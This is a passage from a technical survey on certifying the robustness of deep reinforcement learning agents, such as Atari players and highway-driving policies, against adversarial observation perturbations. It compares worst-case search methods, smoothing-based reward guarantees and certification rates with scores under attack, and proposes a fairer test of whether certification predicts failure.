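The search keeps a list of unfinished paths, which at first contains only the starting state with a score of zero. It takes a path off the list and calculates the range of values each action could have under any error within the budget. An action counts as possible if the top of its range is at least as high as the bottom of every other action's range. Suppose the ranges on the highway are 17 to 19 for doing nothing, 16.5 to 18.5 for slowing down and 4 to 8 for changing lanes. Slowing down is possible because 18.5 is above 17, but changing lanes is not, because its value is at most 8. The search tries each possible action in the simulator, adds the reward to the score and puts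 the new path on the list. When an episode ends, the search compares its total reward with the lowest so far. It stops when the list is empty.

The AWC cannot be higher than the true worst-case return, because the search includes every action that a real error can cause. It may also include actions that no error can cause, since the ranges are only bounds.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that the AWC is a lower bound only if both the policy and the environment are deterministic. In a random environment, trying an action once shows only one of its possible outcomes, which may be a lucky one. An evaluator can get around this by fixing the random draws before each search, repeating the search with many sets of draws, and averaging the minimums. Apart from sampling error, this average cannot exceed the true worst-case return, because each search in effect picks its actions knowing the later draws,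 and a real adversary without that knowledge cannot push the average return any lower.

The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) avoids the branching by following a single path. At each step, it uses the same ranges to find the possible actions, then takes the one with the lowest estimated value. Its running time therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the episode.

The greedy path can miss the worst outcome. Suppose an error can make the highway agent do nothing (estimated total 18), change lanes (15) or brake hard (12). The greedy path follows the lowest estimate, so the car brakes. If every state after that is certified, the episode ends with a total of 12, which is the GWC. But changing lanes would have put the car beside a lorry, where a second error could cause a crash and a total of 3, which is the AWC. The estimate of 15 does not reflect this danger because it is calculated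 as if nothing disturbs the agent afterwards.

The GWC can also be too low. If the bounds are loose, the greedy path may include a terrible action that no error within the budget can cause, so a low GWC does not show that an attack would succeed. In a deterministic setting, the GWC is never below the AWC, but it can be above or below the true worst-case return. A high GWC therefore does not guarantee any minimum score.

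### The first 80 steps of Freeway

To check the shortcut, Oikarinen and colleagues needed a task short enough for the full search, so they used the first 80 steps of Freeway and asked whether the agent would complete one crossing, which earns a point. They ran 20 episodes at each budget. The budgets below are in brightness levels per pixel, and the agent had trained with a budget of one level.

| Budget | Episodes where greedy and absolute searches agreed |
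|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 of 20 |
| 1.2 | 20 of 20 |
| 1.3 and 1.4 together | 37 of 40 |
| 1.5 | 20 of 20 |

In the other three episodes, the greedy path completed the crossing, but some other sequence of possible actions did not. Oikarinen and colleagues also found a weaker correlation between the certification rate and the AWC, but gave no coefficient.

The overall agreement, 97 episodes out of 100, probably overstates the shortcut's accuracy. The two searches always agree when the adversary cannot prevent a crossing, and they are likely to agree when almost any bad action prevents it. At budgets of 1.3 and 1.4, the greedy search was wrong in 7.5% of episodes (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 20%). Even this interval assumes that episodes are independent, but Freeway's traffic is much the same from game to game.

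Freeway may also be an unusually easy game for a greedy search. An adversary mostly needs to waste the chicken's time, and small delays add up, so taking the worst action at each step is a good strategy. In the highway example, the adversary has to accept a smaller loss to the agent now to cause a larger one later. Eighty steps are also only about 4% of a Freeway game.

A simplified crossing shows why the certification rate need not follow the worst case. Suppose the chicken needs 50 upward moves and has 80 steps to make them. At 20 of the 50 clean states, an error can make it wait for one step, so the certification rate is 0.60. If the state after each wait is certified, the adversary can waste at most 20 steps. The chicken then arrives by step 70 in all 2^20 sequences, and the AWC is 1. If the chicken instead remains uncertified while it waits, the adversary can hold it at the first such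 state until time runs out, and the AWC is 0. The clean trajectory and the certification rate are the same in both cases.

### Raising the budget one branch at a time

An absolute search gives an answer for one budget. *CROP* includes a tree search, CROP-LoRE, that works through all the budgets at which the answer could change. It uses smoothing and calculates several radii at each state instead of one, replacing the runner-up in the earlier formula with the action ranked k + 1:

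r^k = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q_{k+1})].

If an adversary's budget is below r^k, it can only make the agent take one of its k highest-valued actions. In the earlier highway example, values ran from 0 to 20, σ was 0.5, and the two best actions had averages of 17 and 14. If the other three actions have averages of 10, 6 and 3, the radii r^1 to r^4 are 0.128, 0.259, 0.390 and 0.518, before any allowance for sampling error. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 is therefore limited to the top two actions, and one with a budget of 0.3 to the top three.

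The search begins with a budget of zero, which allows only the clean path. It puts every alternative action on this path into a queue, ordered by the budget needed to cause it. In the earlier five-step episode, the radii were 0.30, 0.11, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.02. The fifth step needs the smallest budget, so the search returns the simulator to that step, takes the second-best action and records the final score. The next alternative is at the third step, at a budget of 0.05. Taking it creates a new branch, whose fourth and fifth steps have their own radii. The search follows every action that a budget of 0.05 allows there and adds the others to the queue. The tree changes only at the critical budgets where a new action becomes possible, so the guaranteed return stays constant between them and can fall only when the budget reaches one.

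Wu and colleagues save time by storing earlier results and by dropping branches that cannot lower the current minimum score. If rewards are never negative, they can drop a path once its score reaches that minimum. To use this rule in Pong, they counted a lost ball as zero instead of −1. (They write "Freeway", but only Pong has a ball to lose.) The Pong guarantee therefore covers only the points the agent wins. An agent that wins two points and loses none gets the same figure as one that wins two and loses five, so the guarantee does not show who wins the game.

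CROP-LoRE requires a deterministic environment and a simulator that can return to earlier states, but it does not need the simulator's equations. Each run covers one starting state. Wu and colleagues limited the search to 200 steps in the Atari games and ten in CartPole and Highway. Ten steps are a third of a full Highway episode, so a guarantee over those steps does not rule out a later crash.

Even with these limits, the searches took from a few hours to four or five days. At two to nine seconds per state, a search can cover about 48,000 to 216,000 states in five days. A tree that split in two at every step would exceed 216,000 states after 17 splits, so these searches can finish only if most states are certified or most branches are abandoned or merged. Being 95% confident that all 48,000 certificates hold would require about 46,000 noisy copies per state instead of 10,000, making the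 search take about 4.6 times as long.

The guarantees for Freeway are small whole numbers, since an agent can make only about three crossings in 200 steps.

| Agent | Budget (ℓ2) | Crossings guaranteed with less noise | Crossings guaranteed with more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN trained with bounds | 0.001 | 3 (σ = 0.005) | 1 (large σ) |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 2 (σ = 0.75) | 1 (σ = 1.0) |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 1 (σ = 1.5) | 0 (σ = 4.0) |

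More noise generally gave better guarantees against large budgets in Freeway. In Pong, the search could guarantee a score above zero only with little noise and small budgets.

Wu and colleagues also attacked each agent once from the same starting state. Over a wide range of budgets, the score under attack equalled the guaranteed minimum. When the two are equal, that score is the exact worst-case return from that start (unless the certificate is false), because the worst case cannot be below the guarantee or above the score of an actual attack. In the highway task, the two figures differed noticeably for some heavily smoothed agents, so the attack was too weak, the guarantee was too low, or both.

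### Searching for crashes instead of low scores

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) search for unsafe states instead of low scores, because a low score on the highway may mean only that the car drove slowly. They argue that attacks are rare, and that during an attack it matters whether the car crashes, not how efficiently it drives.

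Their agent has two networks. The first turns a camera image into a short description of the true state, such as the positions of nearby vehicles, and the second chooses an action from that description. The description makes it possible to specify which states are unsafe, which would be very hard to do from pixels.

The proof at each step also has two parts. It first bounds how far an error in the image can move the description, then finds every action the second network might take within those bounds. Suppose the next car is 20 metres away, an error can move the estimate to anything between 17 and 23 metres, and the agent brakes when the estimate is below 18. The agent could then either brake or drive on. The second part treats the quantities in the description as if they varied independently, so it may include combinations that no disturbed image would produce.

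Tree-based adversarial safety certification (TASC) first runs the undisturbed episode from a known starting state and returns a safe budget of zero if that episode reaches an unsafe state. Otherwise, it searches a fixed list of budgets for the largest at which the adversary cannot cause an unsafe state within a set number of steps. It needs a simulator and a way to recognise a crash after it happens. The result, such as "no crash is possible below a budget of 0.02", addresses episode failure directly.

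Proving safety at a given budget still requires covering every branch, but finding one crash is enough to refuse the certificate. The level-crossing agent described earlier, with its rate of 0.999, would be easy to check because its path splits only once, at the crossing, where one branch hits the train. The agent with two equivalent lanes is not certified in any state, so its 1,000 steps allow 2^1000 sequences, none of which ends in a crash. A search could certify this agent only by recognising that the branches keep reaching equivalent states. A refused certificate does not show that a real error could cause the crash.

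### Guarantees on the score without checking actions

A tree search still checks which actions are possible at each state. Other methods add random noise to every observation during the episode and calculate a guarantee from the distribution of final scores. They allow any action to change, without checking whether a particular one did.

Wu and colleagues call their version CROP-GRe. At each step, the agent acts on a single noisy copy of its observation, so it runs the network only once per decision, while the smoothed agent in the tree search runs it 10,000 times. The evaluator plays 10,000 noisy episodes without an adversary and records the scores. With episodes of 500 steps, most of these experiments took less than three hours.

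One guarantee concerns the average score. An adversary with a budget of ε at each of H steps can lower it by at most

(J_max − J_min)/σ · √(2/π) · ε · √H,

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible scores. In Pong these are 21 and −21. With σ = 0.03, ε = 0.001 and 500 steps, the formula allows a loss of 25 points out of 42, although the budget is only about a quarter of what it takes to change one pixel by one brightness level. Wu and colleagues themselves consider this bound too loose to be useful.

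Their other guarantee concerns percentiles and is much tighter. Under attack, the p-th percentile of the score is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

With the same figures and p = 50%, p′ is 22.8%. The evaluator sorts the 10,000 scores and takes roughly the 2,280th from the bottom, or one slightly lower to allow for sampling error. If that game was a win, the median game under attack is also a win.

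A guarantee for the median still allows the adversary to ruin almost half the episodes. To bound rarer failures, the evaluator has to choose a smaller p. With p = 1%, p′ is 0.11%, and after the allowance for sampling error, the guaranteed score is about the sixth-lowest of the 10,000 recorded. For episodes of 500 steps, the method stops working when the budget ε exceeds about 0.15σ, because p′ is then so small that even the lowest recorded score is not a safe bound. In Pong, the agents tolerate a σ of at most about 0.03, so the largest usable budget is about 0.0046 per step, little more than one brightness level on one pixel.

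CROP-GRe's proof treats the adversary's errors as a sequence fixed in advance, so it does not cover an adversary that watches the game and adapts. Kumar and colleagues, whose policy smoothing uses the same kind of noise, proved the adaptive case. If the noisy agent reaches some target score in a share p of its episodes without an attack, then under attack it still reaches the target in a share of at least

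Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where B is the adversary's ℓ2 budget for the whole episode. An adversary that can use ε at every step has a total budget of B = ε√H, which gives the same shift as in the percentile formula. Their theorem therefore supplies the protection against adaptive adversaries that CROP-GRe's own proof lacks.

If the target score is a pass mark, the theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of episode failure. Suppose an agent with noise σ = 0.5 fails in 1% of episodes without an attack, and the adversary has a budget of 0.05 at each step.

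| Steps per episode | Total budget B | Most episodes that can fail under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27 | 3.8% |
| 200 | 0.71 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 80% |

This calculation does not use the certification rate. An agent with a rate of zero can have these guarantees if it still reaches the target when noise keeps changing its actions. In Pong, for example, noise can change the agent's actions while the ball is far from the paddle, and the agent can still reach the target. An agent that succeeds despite this noise does not need to take exactly the right action at every step, and a small extra shift in its observations has a limited effect.

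The drawback is that the agent must always act on noisy observations. An agent that needs sharp images may fail often even without an adversary, and then the theorem can guarantee little. The method also fails in long episodes when the per-step budget is large, because B grows with the square root of episode length.

Later work changes what the guarantee covers or tries to strengthen it. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (ReCePS, 2023) extends guarantees on total reward to other norms and to disturbed actions. The training method in *CAMP in the Odyssey* is meant to raise the guaranteed return for the whole episode. The risk-averse bounds of Li and colleagues (September 2026) are more sensitive to rare bad episodes than a bound on the average.

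### Do actions and rewards give the same ranking?

Wu and colleagues applied their per-state certificates and their reward guarantees to the same agents, so their results show whether both measures would lead an evaluator to choose the same agent. The comparison includes RADIAL, the two versions of SA-DQN (one trained with bounds, the other against simulated attacks), CARRL (Everett and colleagues' method of choosing actions by their lower bounds) and GradDQN (which also trains against attacks).

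| Task | Best by certified actions | Best by guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | RADIAL, then SA-DQN (bounds), then SA-DQN (attacks) | The same order |
| Pong | SA-DQN (bounds) | SA-DQN (bounds) in the tree search, both SA-DQN versions in CROP-GRe |
| Highway | CARRL with little noise, and SA-DQN (attacks) over the widest range of noise | CARRL with little noise, RADIAL with heavy noise |
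| CartPole | CARRL as noise increases, though GradDQN also tolerates heavy noise | CARRL or RADIAL, with GradDQN last in the tree search |

The agreement in the two Atari games is weaker evidence than it looks because the tree search builds its branches from the per-state radii. An agent with large radii therefore has few branches and automatically keeps most of its reward. CROP-GRe is a more independent check because it does not use those radii. Wu and colleagues also read the rankings off plotted curves without a statistical test and started each tree search from a single state.

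Even in Freeway, the ranking by actions depends on the noise level. RADIAL had the largest radii for every σ up to 1.0, but at σ = 4.0 both versions of SA-DQN had radii above 2.0, exceeding RADIAL's peak, with no loss of undisturbed score. If each agent could use its best noise level, SA-DQN would rank first.

RADIAL's lead in Freeway may also reflect little skill. Wu and colleagues describe its training as minimising a worst-case loss, which matches the first RADIAL variant, the one that scored about as well as an agent that always moves up. Such an agent would make about two crossings in 200 steps, the same number the tree search guaranteed for RADIAL at a budget of 1.2. The guarantee fell to one crossing with more noise, so RADIAL cannot have been repeating a single action regardless of the screen. But if it mostly ignored the traffic, noise would rarely change its actions, and it would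 do well on both kinds of certificate.

On the highway, an evaluator using heavy smoothing would choose SA-DQN (attacks) for stable actions and RADIAL for guaranteed reward. The training methods may explain this difference. SA-DQN's loss penalises any change in the top action, whereas RADIAL's worst-case loss concerns errors in the estimated values, so a RADIAL agent may change its action more often but lose less reward when it does. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Part of the difference could also come from the horizon, because they measured how stable the actions were over 30 steps but ran the tree search for only ten. However, RADIAL also ranked first with heavy noise under CROP-GRe, which covered all 30 steps.

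## Comparisons across trained agents: rates against attacked scores

If the certification rate predicts how badly an episode can go, agents with higher rates should keep more of their score under attack. Two papers report the figures needed to check this for the same four Atari games and the same budget of 1/255. Zhang and colleagues tested each agent in 50 episodes, and Oikarinen and colleagues tested theirs in 20.

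Both attacked the agents with projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step of the game, the attacker changes the observation in several small moves, each in the direction that most weakens the agent's preference for its chosen action, and pulls the observation back whenever a move exceeds the budget. Oikarinen and colleagues also calculated the GWC, which follows the worst action the bounds allow at each step.

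### Rates and scores side by side

The table below gives eleven of these results. "Bounds" and "attacks" mark the two versions of SA-DQN. "Loss" marks the RADIAL variant that minimises a worst-case training loss, and "overlap" marks the one that penalises overlap between actions. A3C agents learn action probabilities instead of values.

| Game | Agent | Rate | Clean score | Score under PGD | GWC | Tested by |
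|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 0.000 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| Pong | Standard A3C | 0.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| Pong | SA-DQN (attacks) | 0.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | not measured | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pong | RADIAL-A3C (overlap) | 0.755 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN (loss) | 0.950 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 2.45 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
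| Pong | SA-DQN (bounds) | 1.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C (loss) | 0.627 | 760.0 | 704.5 | 445.5 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN (overlap) | 0.981 | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN (bounds) | 0.475 | 44,638 | 44,732 | not measured | Zhang and colleagues |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN (bounds) | 0.602 | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0.0 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
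| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN (overlap) | 0.994 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | Oikarinen and colleagues |

In some rows, agents with higher certification rates score higher under attack, as expected. The standard DQN has no certificates in Pong and loses every game under attack, while the agents with rates of 0.98 or more keep nearly all of their score. Of the two BankHeist agents, the one with the higher rate also has the higher attacked score. The other rows are harder to explain.

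### Agents that break the pattern

An agent with a certification rate of zero can do well or badly under attack. The attack-trained SA-DQN has a rate of zero in every game, but under PGD it keeps its full score in Pong, 81% of its score in BankHeist, 70% in Freeway and 60% in RoadRunner. Zhang and colleagues also tested a DQN trained by an older method that attacks half of the training frames. It also has a rate of zero in every game, and it loses every Pong game by 21 points under attack.

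An agent can have a rate of zero and a good attacked score without special training. The standard A3C agent in Pong still wins every game by 21 points under PGD. Its GWC is −21, so its true worst case could be almost any score. PGD may be too weak to find the worst errors, or the bounds may allow actions that no error can cause. However, PGD at 5/255 lowers the agent's score to −17.85.

Of two other Pong agents, the one with the higher certification rate scores lower under attack. RADIAL-DQN (loss) is certified at 95% of its states, but its GWC is only 2.45. RADIAL-A3C (overlap) has no certificate at about a quarter of the states it visits, yet neither the greedy search nor PGD at five times the budget lowers its score. This would make sense if its uncertified states occur mostly when the ball is far away, as in the rallies that Wu and colleagues examined.

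That low GWC is weaker evidence against the rate than it looks, because the agent plays badly even when undisturbed. Its clean score is 9.9 ± 3.6 and its GWC is 2.45 ± 4.3. Oikarinen and colleagues label these uncertainties as standard deviations, but they must be standard errors. In Freeway, for example, they give the standard DQN's average as 33.9 ± 0.07. Whole-number scores with that average have a standard deviation of at least 0.3, and dividing 0.3 by √20 gives 0.07. The drop from 9.9 to 2.45 is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

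The same correction shows that the agent lost some games even without an adversary. A standard error of 3.6 over 20 games implies a standard deviation of about 16 points per game. If the agent had won every game, its scores would lie between 1 and 21, and with a mean of 9.9 their standard deviation could be at most about 10. Its certificates therefore mostly guarantee that it will keep playing the same way, even though that way sometimes loses.

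In Zhang and colleagues' RoadRunner test, the bound-trained SA-DQN has certificates at fewer than half of its states, but PGD does not lower its score. The score was still 44,678 when they increased the attack from ten to 50 iterations per step. In Oikarinen and colleagues' test, the certification rate was 0.602 and the GWC was zero. The agent's worst-case return at 1/255 could therefore be close to its clean score or close to zero. An attack that plans several steps ahead could lower the top of this range, and tighter bounds could raise the bottom.

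### The overall correlation

Neither paper calculates a correlation between rate and worst case, but Oikarinen and colleagues' full table contains enough data for one. It gives a rate for 25 agents, counting each game separately, and 17 are above zero. Dividing an agent's GWC by its clean score gives the share of the score it keeps. For Pong, 21 is first added to both scores so that a 21-point defeat counts as zero. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the agents' order by rate with their order by share kept. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

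| Outcome compared with the rate at 1/255 | Agents | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share kept in GWC at 1/255 | 17 | 0.71 |
| The same, BankHeist only | 5 | 1.0 |
| The same, RoadRunner only | 4 | 0.8 |
| The same, Pong only | 5 | 0.0 |
| Share kept under PGD at 1/255 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Share kept under PGD at 5/255 | 17 | 0.2 |

The 0.71 figure excludes the eight agents with a rate of zero. Including them would raise it to 0.89, mainly because all eight keep almost no reward in the GWC calculation. A very low GWC is unsurprising at a rate of zero, because the greedy search can choose from at least two actions at every state on the clean trajectory.

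In these four games, all eleven agents with rates above 0.9 have a GWC of at least 76% of their clean score. Among the six with lower nonzero rates, GWC ranges from 0% to 100% of the clean score, so a middling rate is uninformative about GWC.

The correlation of 0.71 is an unreliable guide to other agents because pooling the games mixes differences between agents with differences between tasks. The three Freeway agents all have rates of at least 0.998 and keep their whole score, which raises the pooled correlation without showing that the rate distinguishes between them. Within Pong, where four of the five agents keep their whole score and the fifth has the middle rate, the correlation is exactly zero.

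The agents are also far from independent. They come from only five training methods, apparently with one trained network per method and game. Oikarinen and colleagues started all their RADIAL-DQN agents from the standard networks that Zhang and colleagues released, and chose most training settings based on what worked best in Pong. Even with 17 independent agents, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.35 to 0.89.

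A more basic problem is that the GWC uses the same kind of bounds as the rate. If a network's bounds are loose, fewer states are certified and the greedy search has more bad actions to choose from. Loose bounds alone can therefore lower both figures and produce a correlation, even if no real attack would succeed.

PGD does not use the bounds, so it provides a more independent check. The rate's correlation with the share of score kept under PGD at 1/255 is about 0.6, but that share varies little, since all 17 agents keep at least 91% of their score. PGD does much more damage at 5/255, where the correlation with the rate at 1/255 falls to 0.2. In Pong, the bound-trained SA-DQN has a perfect rate at 1/255 but averages −19.75 under PGD at 5/255, while RADIAL-A3C (overlap), with a rate of 0.755, still wins every game by 21 points. SA-DQN's low score does not contradict its certificates, which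 cover only perturbations up to 1/255.

### Later papers that report the rate

Researchers still use the certification rate, mainly in papers on value-based agents trained on Atari games. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* used it in 2023, and the two papers on CAR-DQN used it in 2024 and 2025.

The 2024 CAR-DQN paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, reports more agents that resist attack despite a certification rate of zero. Like SA-DQN, CAR-DQN has one version trained against simulated attacks and another trained with bounds. At the smallest budget, the attack-trained version has no certified states but keeps all of its Pong score under PGD, 95% of its BankHeist score and 87% of its RoadRunner score.

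In BankHeist, the bound-trained version's certification rate falls from 0.974 at the smallest budget to zero at the two larger ones. Its score under PGD falls much less, from 1,347.6 to 1,332.0 and then 1,191.0, which is still 88% of its clean score. In RoadRunner, the rate also falls to zero, from 0.760, but the agent keeps only 58% and then 32% of its clean score. A rate of zero at these budgets shows only that the bounds have become too loose to certify anything.

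*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* reports scores under still stronger attacks, and these scores show how quickly an agent's performance can fall outside its certified budget. SA-DQN's average BankHeist score falls from 1,126 to 63 and then to 16 as the budget increases. The score of the paper's own agent, SortRL-DQN, falls only from 1,299.1 to 1,193.8 over the same range.

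### Stronger attacks and other measures

Other papers judge agents mainly by their scores under a range of attacks. Liang, Sun and colleagues compared Atari agents at a budget of 3/255 in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) and included no certification rate in their main results. They too object that step-by-step bounds ignore how attacks change the states an agent visits.

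Their results also show that PGD scores can be far above the worst case. They also tested MinBest, which minimises the probability of the agent's best action, and PA-AD, in which a second agent learns by trial and error how to steer the first one towards a low score. In Freeway, SA-DQN kept all 30 of its points under PGD but scored 18.3 under MinBest and 9.5 under PA-AD. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN scored 38,576 under PGD but only 1,290 under PA-AD. SA-DQN scored higher under PA-AD, at 5,516, although its certification rate in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests was much lower (0.602 against 0.994). Those rates were for a budget of 1/255 and the attacks used 3/255, so the reversal shows only that the rates do not carry over to the larger budget.

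Liang and colleagues' own method, WocaR, weights its stability penalty by the difference in value between the best and worst actions in each state, so the network becomes most stable where a mistake would do the most harm. An agent trained this way could have a lower certification rate than SA-DQN but perform better in the worst case.

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) reports certified radii instead of a rate. Its agent, S-DQN, acts on noisy copies of the screen, like the smoothed agents of Wu and colleagues, but first passes each copy through a network trained to remove the noise. It then counts how often each action has the highest value. The certified radius follows the same formula as in Wu and colleagues' work, but uses each action's share of the count instead of rescaled values, so S-DQN doesn't need an estimate of the highest and lowest values the network can produce.

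They compared S-DQN with older agents smoothed by Wu and colleagues' method. The table below lists some of these agents with their scores under an attack adapted to smoothing. The attack can change every pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels.

| Game | Smoothed agent | Certified radius (ℓ2) | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | S-DQN | 0.0619 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
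| Pong | SA-DQN | 0.0615 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 0.0000 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 0.0000 | 22.2 | 0.0 |

The two Pong agents have nearly the same radius, but one wins almost every point, while the other, SA-DQN, loses every point even without an attack. Smoothing ruined SA-DQN's play, and its certificates apply only to the smoothed agent. The two Freeway agents both have a radius of zero, but the attack reduces one agent's score to zero and doesn't lower the other's at all.

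These radii depend heavily on the small number of noisy copies. Sun and colleagues used 100 per state because they consider the original work's 10,000 impractical. With 100 copies and a 5% chance of error, Wu and colleagues' method certifies a state only if the values of the two best actions differ by more than 24% of the whole range of values, which helps explain the zeros. For S-DQN, the radius cannot exceed about 1.16 times the noise level σ, even if all 100 copies agree. In RoadRunner, where σ = 0.05, that limit is 0.058 and S-DQN built on RADIAL has a radius of 0.0576, so its radius mostly reflects the researchers' choice of noise and number of copies.

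The attacks in the table are also much larger than the certified radii. On an 84-by-84 image, a change of 0.05 to every pixel has an ℓ2 size of 4.2, about 68 times the radius of the S-DQN agent in Pong. Scores can still be guaranteed at smaller budgets. The smoothed SA-DQN has a radius of zero in RoadRunner, but a percentile bound like the one in CROP-GRe guarantees it 17,900 points, 97% of its clean average, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.001 per step.

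The choice of attack matters for smoothed agents too. In Freeway, ordinary PGD lowered the score of Sun and colleagues' S-DQN only from 34.0 to 32.0, while their adapted version lowered it to 6.6. A better attack could therefore change any correlation between certificates and attacked scores.

### Recent work without a rate

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 measure robustness over whole episodes. *CAMP in the Odyssey* reports the expected return at each budget. In Pong, this return is the share of games won, so it measures episode failure directly. Li and colleagues found that risk-averse training generally raises their lower bounds, especially at large budgets, but that more risk aversion is not always better.

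For continuous actions, the measure closest to the certification rate is the average distance between the agent's action probabilities with and without an attack. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) use this average over clean states to bound the loss of reward. They also prove that removing connections from a trained network cannot worsen a looser bound based on the size of its weights. A better bound does not imply a better worst case, because the network may have been just as stable before pruning.

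*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant in Zhang and colleagues' theorem and replaces its maximum over states with an average. For a deep Q-network, this gives the bound derived earlier from Achiam and colleagues' theorem. That bound depends on the share of uncertified states, so the certification rate is still relevant to current theory, although the paper's experiments do not report one.

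Those experiments show that training for stable actions is not enough to keep scores high under attack. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty scored 6,129 undisturbed and 401 under the worst of three kinds of attack. When Andam and colleagues adjusted the weight of the same penalty during training, the agent scored 5,763 and 3,866. They did not publish how much each agent's actions could change, so we can't tell whether a stability measure would have predicted the difference.

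The benchmark *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to test such predictions. It evaluated 17 robust training algorithms and several standard ones under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including changes to actions and physics as well as observations. The disturbance an algorithm was designed to resist did not reliably predict where it performed well. A measure of what the training aimed for, such as the certification rate for SA-DQN, may predict performance no better.

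### A fair test of prediction

None of these studies was designed to test whether the rate predicts failure. A suitable test would train many networks on each game separately, using several methods and different random seeds. Detecting a rank correlation of 0.5 within a game, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 29 independent networks, and detecting one of 0.3 requires about 85. The test should include every network that plays competently when undisturbed. Andam and colleagues reported only the agents that did best under attack, which is reasonable for comparing training methods but would leave out the failures that the rate is supposed to predict.

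The comparison should use the same budget, proof method and start states for all networks. The researchers would calculate each network's certification rate on half of the start states and its score under attack on the other half, so that a few unusual starts cannot influence both numbers.

The test should measure episode failure instead of an average score. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows how to count failures precisely. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot fails if it does not reach its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Over 10,000 undisturbed episodes, one agent failed 10.6% of the time, with an upper confidence limit of 11.3%. Random noise in the observations raised the failure rate to as much as 31.8%. Random noise does not produce the worst case, so the test would use attacks instead, but it could count failures the same way.

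Andam and colleagues summarise the episodes under each attack by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters. An agent that crashes in a fifth of its episodes could have the same interquartile mean as one that never crashes.

The attacks should include learned ones, since PGD misses so much, and should not use the bounds that produced the certification rate. No single attack is the strongest against every agent. In Andam and colleagues' Walker2d tests, for example, PA-AD was the most damaging attack against one of their new agents and the least damaging against an agent trained with RADIAL's method. They ran 2,328 versions of three attacks against each agent, with 1,000 episodes per version.

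Choosing the most damaging of 2,328 attacks exaggerates the damage. If all the attacks were equally strong and single-episode scores varied by 1,000 points, the lowest average would be about 110 points too low by chance. The researchers should therefore use some episodes to choose the strongest attack and new ones to count failures.

A full set of attacks took Andam and colleagues 1,382 processor-hours per agent and task, or about 117,000 processor-hours for 85 agents. Running only 40 versions of the attack that needed the least computation, as they did to screen agents, would take about 1,350 processor-hours for all 85. These figures are for small networks that control simulated robots, and networks that process images would need more processor time.

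The analysis should also show whether the rate adds anything to what an evaluator already knows. A simple model for one game is

log-odds of failure under attack = a + b · (clean failure rate) + c · (1 − certification rate).

If c is clearly positive, agents with more uncertified states fail more often than their undisturbed play would suggest. The researchers should fit the model on some training methods and test it on others, because a pattern among SA-DQN agents may not hold for RADIAL. They should also compare it with models that use the share of fully certified episodes or the score under random noise instead of the rate, both of which are easy to obtain.

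The same data would allow a comparison within each network, because every start has a certification rate from its clean episode and a result under attack. If a network fails more often from starts with low rates, differences in training cannot be the reason. Longer or busier episodes might still have both lower rates and more failures, so the researchers should compare starts whose episodes are similar in length and difficulty.

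## Experiments that disturb selected steps and count failures

Attacking every step shows how much an agent can lose in an episode, but not which steps cause the loss. Disturbing only a few chosen steps can show which ones do.

### From a quarter of the steps to a single one

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. The adversary disturbed the screen only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst, and changed each pixel by less than two brightness levels. On average, disturbing 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as disturbing all of them. In one Pong rally, a disturbance at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up, and it missed the ball. A disturbance at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the result.

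An attack can succeed by disturbing far fewer than a quarter of the steps. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020; not the team that built S-DQN) chose which steps to disturb by predicting where each wrong action would lead, or by training a second agent to pick them.

| Task | Steps disturbed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TORCS, a car-racing simulator | 1 | Usually a crash or loss of control |
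| Pong and Breakout | 2 | The paddle misses the ball |
| Hopper | 1 | Large loss of reward |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Large loss of reward |
| Walker2d | 3 | Large loss of reward |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 5 | Large loss of reward |

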